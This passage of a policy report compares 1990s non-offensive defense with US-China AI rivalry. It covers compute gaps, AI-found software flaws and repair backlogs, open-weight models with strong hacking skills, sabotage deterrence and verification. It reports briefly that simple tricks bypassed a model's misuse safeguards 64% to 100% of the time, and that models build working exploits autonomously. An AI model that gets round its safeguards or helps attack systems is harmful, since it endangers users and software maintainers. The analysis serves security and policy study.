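Foreign researchers wrote most of the regional proposals, which may be one reason governments ignored them. There is little sign, for example, that anyone in Riyadh had asked for the Saudi strongholds. A local author probably helps an idea get a hearing, as Cawthra and his colleagues did in South Africa. But Soviet officials asked Unterseher for his papers even though he was a foreigner. Nor does a lack of local authors explain why Korea's agreement failed. South Korea had its own researcher, Han, and the two Korean governments themselves wrote the promise to eliminate offensive forces.

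Non-offensive defense may also have failed because it was designed for the wrong kind of war. Much of the fighting after 1990 took place inside states, not across borders. This explains much of what happened in southern Africa, where governments needed peacekeepers more than border defenses. It also made the European treaty harder to apply in the South Caucasus. Armed groups there held some tanks and other weapons that no government admitted to owning, which made them hard to limit by treaty. Armenia and Azerbaijan also wanted credit for equipment destroyed in battle, which the treaty did not allow. But Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022 sent armored columns across a border, the kind of attack the designers had planned for. Their neighbors were unprepared in 1990 and only partly prepared in 2022, so the rarity of such wars may have led states to neglect defenses that could still have been useful.

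The end of the Cold War also reduced interest in non-offensive defense, though it opened the way for South Africa's new policy, the Arab-Israeli talks and the Korean agreement of 1991. It may have harmed the proposals most by letting states save money on their armies without redesigning them. South Africa and Ukraine could cut their forces because they expected no invasion, so they had no urgent reason to redesign the remaining forces for defense. Gorbachev, by contrast, had to reassure NATO that his smaller army was also less threatening.

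The Gulf monarchies and the Baltic states also had the alternative of American or NATO protection. This explanation partly overlaps with inequality, since they wanted protectors partly because their neighbors were stronger. Inequality may therefore have contributed indirectly, by leading weak states to seek allies instead of redesigning their armies.

### What five cases cannot settle

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions, especially when the conditions tend to occur together. The states with the worst territorial disputes often also had protectors or unconventional weapons. The researchers picked regions with serious conflicts, where any kind of arms control would have been difficult. This report includes the European treaty and the Chinese agreements because they were carried out, which creates the opposite bias.

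The cases were not independent, since American forces were important in three of them. No government adopted non-offensive defense in full, so there is no successful case to compare with the failures. Official documents show what South Africa's planners rejected and why, but for North Korea outsiders have to rely mostly on its public statements and weapons.

Russia offers a better comparison, because one country dealt with several rivals in the same decade. During the 1990s it met its overall limits facing NATO and accepted inspections from China, but it kept troops in Georgia and Moldova against those governments' wishes. This is probably the best evidence that inequality mattered, but it is not conclusive, because Russia also regarded the former Soviet republics as its sphere of influence and might have treated a stronger Georgia as a greater threat.

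## What the record suggests for AI rivalry between unequal powers

The researchers who proposed non-offensive defense in the 1990s wrote about tanks, artillery and aircraft, not artificial intelligence, so their work applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is worth trying because the problem looks familiar. One country leads in a technology that helps both attackers and defenders, a rival is close behind, and most other countries are far behind both.

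### Two kinds of inequality

The United States leads China in AI, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang puts American developers six to nine months ahead. He also says the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. China is adding electricity much faster than the United States.

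| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | About 7 | 1 |
| AI models released by 2025 | 1,618 | 849 |
| Investment | Microsoft: about $80 billion in 2025 | Alibaba: more than $53 billion over three years |
| Generating capacity added since 2020 | About 200 gigawatts | Nearly 2,000 gigawatts |
| Nuclear plants under construction | 0 | 39 |

The investment figures come from Brookings, an American research organization. The model counts come from the bank MUFG (2026), which took them from Stanford University's AI Index. The other figures are from the Freedom Frequency essay.

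China's state press prefers to compare performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the smallest on record. Chinese models could still be several months behind, because a model can score almost as well as its rival and still reach each level of performance later. The comparison also leaves out how many copies each country can run. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could run about seven times as many.

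Observers disagree about whether China is catching up. BCG Henderson Institute (2026), a consultancy's research arm, found that China was closing the gap in computing power, but according to the Freedom Frequency essay, it is still growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

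Most countries have no leading developer. By MUFG's count, South Asia had released 21 models, and Latin America and the Caribbean two. These counts weight small and large models equally, so they are only a rough guide. Nepal or Peru is in much the same position relative to the United States as Lesotho was relative to South Africa, and its restraint would not make the United States any safer. Restraint by China would help a good deal, because a model slightly worse than the best can still do serious harm.

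### What a defensive AI posture could be

An AI model is harder to classify as offensive or defensive than a tank, because the same model can write a hospital's software and search it for weaknesses. Møller's advice to judge the whole posture therefore seems even more necessary for AI than for armies. A country's AI posture would include its chips, its models, the people who use them, the rules on access, and what its government does with the software weaknesses it discovers.

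The table gives a rough translation of the military designs. It is only an illustration.

| Sign of a defensive army | Nearest equivalent in AI | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Few units able to seize land | Most security work goes into repairing the country's own systems | Finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack |
| Short reach | No hidden access to other countries' networks | Outsiders can't confirm it |
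| Tethered counterattack units | Models that run only on monitored servers | The tether holds the customers, not the owner |
| Low readiness | No stock of unreported flaws | A good model can quickly find new ones |

The third row is both the most promising and the most misleading. If people can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can watch how they use it and cut them off. This limits criminals and foreign governments. But the tether on a South African tank unit was supposed to limit South Africa itself, whereas a tether on a hosted model does not limit the company that owns it or a government that can give the company orders.

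### Software flaws

Software flaws are the best available test of whether AI favors defense, because security researchers can count them. A flaw that lets an outsider take over a computer is dangerous until the software's maintainers write a fix and users install it. In early April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could turn such flaws into working attacks without human help. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners got access to it first. Anthropic hoped they would repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

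Defenders start with some advantages here. They have their own source code, they had the best model first, and a flaw they fix stays fixed. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed or have not yet repaired.

Anthropic and its partners soon found more flaws than anyone could fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who sorted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on November 2.

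| Status | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

About 30,000 more candidate flaws were not in the ledger. Garrity writes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that findings grew by 11,813 in the previous two months and fixes by 15. At that pace, maintainers would need almost 50 years to work through the 4,866.

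The actual record is better than that. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the analysis against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws as patched because some maintainers publish a fix without answering the report. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in a harsh verdict. But 629 is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers.

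Anthropic did much better with its own systems. It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of these may have been minor, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they still suggest that the defender's advantage depends heavily on having paid staff to make repairs. That puts poor countries at a disadvantage, because they run much of the same software with fewer people to maintain it.

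The need to check findings slows the repairs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of them and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Cornelißen's own small project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws described in 80% of its 120 reports. More careful reporting therefore helps, but it also means fewer reports.

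AI can write fixes too, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious software flaws under varied conditions, and counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The models seldom managed this. They often blocked one route and left another open, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The models dated from the middle of 2026, and later ones may do better.

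Attackers don't seem to have taken much advantage of the backlog. VulnCheck credits 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of two of them that attackers have used. The number could be low because attackers are slow, many of the flaws are hard to exploit, or the best attacks remain secret.

### A head start instead of depth

An army with strategic depth can give up land to gain time to prepare. Software defenders have no land to give up, but they gain time when they find flaws before attackers do. Suppose a defender finds a flaw and needs three months to repair it. If attackers need five months from then to find the same flaw, the repair is finished in time. If they need only one, users are exposed for two months.

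Defenders have less and less time to prepare. The Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, so anyone can now download and run it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's limited release had given defenders a head start and that similarly capable models arrived about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an American government testing center also rated GLM-5.3 highly for hacking.

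From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rule assumed nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and that this is no longer true. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to act, but it doesn't give them more people. If they miss it, Anthropic may be telling attackers about a flaw that users can't yet fix.

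### Building defenses first

Some people want to prioritize defense in technology generally. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that developers should speed up technologies that favor defenders. Like Däniker, Buterin used Switzerland as an example, but emphasized its mountains rather than its tanks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organization, wants the US government to accelerate defensive uses of AI as part of its plan for automated AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes technologies that would help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI.

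A country can do all this without trusting anyone, which was a main attraction of non-offensive defense. But better defenses do not always reassure a rival. A fortified border can free troops for an invasion, and an American government that had secured its own networks could attack Chinese ones with less fear of retaliation. Defense-first development would calm the rivalry only if the leading country also limited its attacks or helped others defend themselves.

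Open-source software offers an unusual opportunity for such help. When American researchers repair a program that Chinese hospitals also run, both countries become safer, whereas no Saudi stronghold ever protected Iraq. Such shared repairs are probably the nearest AI equivalent of mutual defensive superiority. They work less well for countries that install updates slowly, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic waits to publish the full technical details after a fix appears, but it is cutting that wait from 45 days to 30.

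### What the leader would gain from holding back

By the earlier arithmetic, a much stronger state gains little safety from a weak neighbor's restraint. This describes the United States' position toward most countries fairly well, but not toward China, because the two could damage each other's networks. Both could benefit from a deal to limit attacks on power grids, for example.

The leader may also want to slow down for its own reasons, as South Africa did when it preferred to spend money on reducing poverty. If developers fear that they can't control a new model, delaying it protects their own country first. A strong rival makes delay less likely, because a developer that fears being overtaken is less willing to wait.

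For that reason, many Americans want a longer lead before accepting any restraint. Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028, one in which democracies are far ahead and one in which China is competitive. To reach the first, it recommends acting against distillation and tightening controls on the chips Chinese developers can get. It says a large lead would also help in talking to Chinese experts about safety. Noahpinion similarly argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

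The argument about time is sensible. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months to fix a problem and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead can't. But the benefit depends on how the leader uses the time. South Africa's planners foresaw no invasion and still insisted on keeping offensive power. The United States had unrivaled military strength after 1991 and did not use that period to make its forces in the Gulf less threatening. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially if its Chinese competitors can't buy chips, so its advice warrants the same caution as an arms maker's view of export rules.

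The value of the chip controls as leverage is even more doubtful. North Korea had good reason to refuse a bargain in which only its own concessions would be irreversible. China could likewise see the controls as an attempt to make its inferiority permanent before talks begin. Beijing wants its developers to buy Chinese chips, according to the Freedom Frequency essay, and BCG Henderson Institute finds that both countries are building AI systems meant to reduce their dependence on each other. As this continues, an offer to relax the controls will be worth less to China.

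The Soviet Union's unequal cuts under the 1990 treaty are the best counterexample, since a shortage of money helped cause them. But Moscow also had rough parity with NATO and a leader who wanted a smaller army, and chip controls don't create either condition.

### What the weaker side may do instead

North Korea could not match South Korea's aircraft, so it built missiles and nuclear weapons. China is also looking for ways to offset American strength, most of them much less alarming. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how limits on their industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other areas. These areas seem to include using AI in manufacturing and combining it with robots.

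Chinese developers also give away models that anyone can download and run, including on American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps Chinese models spread. Even if the United States restricts the chips that enter China, Chinese models can still run on American chips elsewhere.

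GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can trail its rivals in general but nearly match them in one dangerous skill. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested the model separately and found that it completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

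Z.ai probably released GLM-5.3 to win users rather than to arm them, so the comparison with North Korean missiles is limited. Defenders can use the model too, as Fasano and colleagues accept. The analyst Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly linked to it by October 6, more than a month after the release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of evidence should make people less certain that the release was a disaster, although a month is a short time and victims often don't know which model an attacker used.

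A much more aggressive substitute is to damage the leader's AI directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang call this approach "mutual assured AI malfunction." If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and possibly ending with missiles fired at data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe fear of sabotage would deter each government from trying. To make this safer, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build large data centers away from cities.

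The scheme suits unequal rivals in one respect, because China would not need models as good as America's, only the means to break the machines that run them. Like North Korea after it acquired nuclear weapons, China would have something to bargain with that the stronger side had reason to take seriously.

By Møller's definitions, however, it is preventive war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at RAND, similarly objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while this scheme has states strike before the rival has attacked anyone. Jason Ross Arnold added in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government may not be able to tell how close its rival is to superintelligence, so it could miss a real breakthrough or bomb a harmless project.

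Israel could destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it was a single visible building. AI work would be harder to destroy, because developers can spread it over many sites and keep copies of a finished model elsewhere. A threat of sabotage might even lead developers to hide their work, which would make it harder for rivals to see that they were holding back. Such threats seem best suited to the slow, visible stage of building data centers and least suited to the moment when a new capability appears.

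### Relying on someone else's models

States without a leading AI developer need an outside supplier for their defenses, much as the Gulf monarchies relied on American forces. For AI defenses, the supplier is usually a company. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the three tiers into which the company had sorted access to its security models by October. A hospital network in Kenya could deserve access and still get it later than others.

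Anthropic has good reasons to be selective about who gets access, because some applicants would use the model for attacks. But a country that builds its defenses around a foreign model can lose them through a policy change it has no say in. It may also have little reason to train its own specialists while the service is good, as Saudi Arabia had little reason to build strongholds while the Americans stayed. The shortage of people to repair software suggests that neglecting that training would be a mistake even if nobody ever withdrew the model.

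A government could instead download an open model and run it at home. Nobody else could then switch it off, the same advantage North Korea saw in controlling its own weapons. The model would be some months behind, and the government would need chips and engineers. Using Chinese models for some tasks and American ones for others may become harder, because the BCG Henderson Institute thinks the two countries' systems are growing incompatible and that other countries may have to choose between them.

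Two proposals from 2025 would have middle-sized countries act together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, proposes that they pool their money, researchers and computing power to build leading models of their own. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, has nearly the opposite aim. The coalition it proposes would ban the most dangerous AI research among its members, verify compliance, and use export controls and other joint pressure to bring in the superpowers.

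The first plan would have to overcome a very large spending gap. According to Brookings, the four biggest American data center operators planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. A coalition could settle for models good enough for defense, but then it would be competing with free Chinese ones. It might also fail the way the Damascus Declaration did, if its members came to prefer American protection.

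Under the ban, weaker states would have to pressure stronger ones, which rarely worked in the regional cases. But weaker states do have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to the main supplier of machines for making advanced chips, and other countries have important factories, materials or customers. In the 1990s, China accepted border limits alongside Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan partly because it wanted their help against separatists. A coalition would need to offer or withhold something that the United States and China want as much as China wanted that help. Many of its likely members depend on American military protection, so Washington could pressure them in return.

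### Can anyone see the posture?

A government that had adopted a defensive AI posture would have trouble proving it. Satellites can photograph tanks moving away from a border. They can also photograph a large data center, and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are designing medicines or attacking a foreign bank.

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor what the chips are doing, and ways for employees to report violations. Anyone who cheated would have to defeat several methods at once. Much of the technology still needed building or serious testing, and the monitoring could be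 used to spy or to concentrate power.

IFP recommends that an American government testing center and industry develop verification technology through an AI Verification Consortium, and that the center receive at least $84 million a year. Noahpinion presents verification as a way to make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. IFP's recommendation is easy to accept because working equipment would give future negotiators more choices without committing anyone to an agreement.

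China's long record of border inspections gives some hope that AI inspections could work. But the border inspectors count tanks in places that matter little to China's main army, while AI inspectors would have to get close to the most valuable commercial secrets in either country. In Korea, a dispute over nuclear inspections helped end the talks before either side had moved any weapons.

Open models are easier to examine. Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic, Irregular and the US government had all published tests of it. Testers could check Z.ai's public claim that it had built in several layers of protection against misuse. Z.ai had also delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds. An AI governance researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) thought no Chinese developer had publicly given that reason for a delay before.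 Fasano and colleagues then found that simple tricks got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Outsiders can't examine America's best closed models in the same way. The Chinese government has to rely largely on what American companies publish and what its spies learn. So the weaker side's posture is in one respect more visible than the leader's, although anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and remove its limits. Anthropic's ledger is a modest exception on the American side, and Garrity could criticize the company's record because the company had published it.

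### The case against the comparison

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think that the 1990s offer no lessons for AI rivalry, because non-offensive defense assumed that an invader had to cross a border and advance through country the defender knew well. A cyberattack can start inside the target's own network, so a web of local units can't wear it down along the way. Møller's rule that a counterattack should stop at the border is almost meaningless when the attacker may be using a hijacked server in a third country.

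Governments also owned the armies they negotiated about, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Companies made the decisions to restrict Mythos Preview and to publish GLM-5.3. Models can also spread in ways that tanks can't, because a thief can copy the weights, a competitor can train its own model on the answers (distillation), or the developer can give the model away. A limit on the number of tanks is effective because each new tank takes a factory and months of work, but copying a model costs almost nothing.

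The skeptic's best point may be that AI changes faster than states can negotiate. China and its neighbors took about twelve years to negotiate and carry out their border limits. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, AI models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. A cap on a particular ability would probably be out of date before negotiators could sign it. A posture that looked defensive could also come to look offensive within months, even if no government had changed its plans.

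These objections rule out copying the military designs, because strongholds, tethered tanks and withdrawal zones have no close equivalent in AI. They also rule out any formula that assumes a fixed defender's advantage, since that advantage now depends on how quickly people can repair software and on whose model is newest.

The lessons about bargaining apply better to AI, because they concern governments more than weapons. A leading country that gives up nothing still has to explain why its rival should give something up. A country that relies on a protector still has less reason to build its own defenses, whether the protector provides aircraft or access to an AI model. Some parts of AI also change slowly. Building factories and power stations and training engineers takes years, and according to the Freedom Frequency essay, Chinese chips will need at least another decade to approach the best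 American ones. An agreement about chips could therefore last longer than one about what models can do.

The reply is weaker on private developers and copying. Governments can regulate companies, and American chip controls show that they are willing to. But a government can't recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing weights tomorrow, anyone who had kept a copy of GLM-5.3 could still use it.
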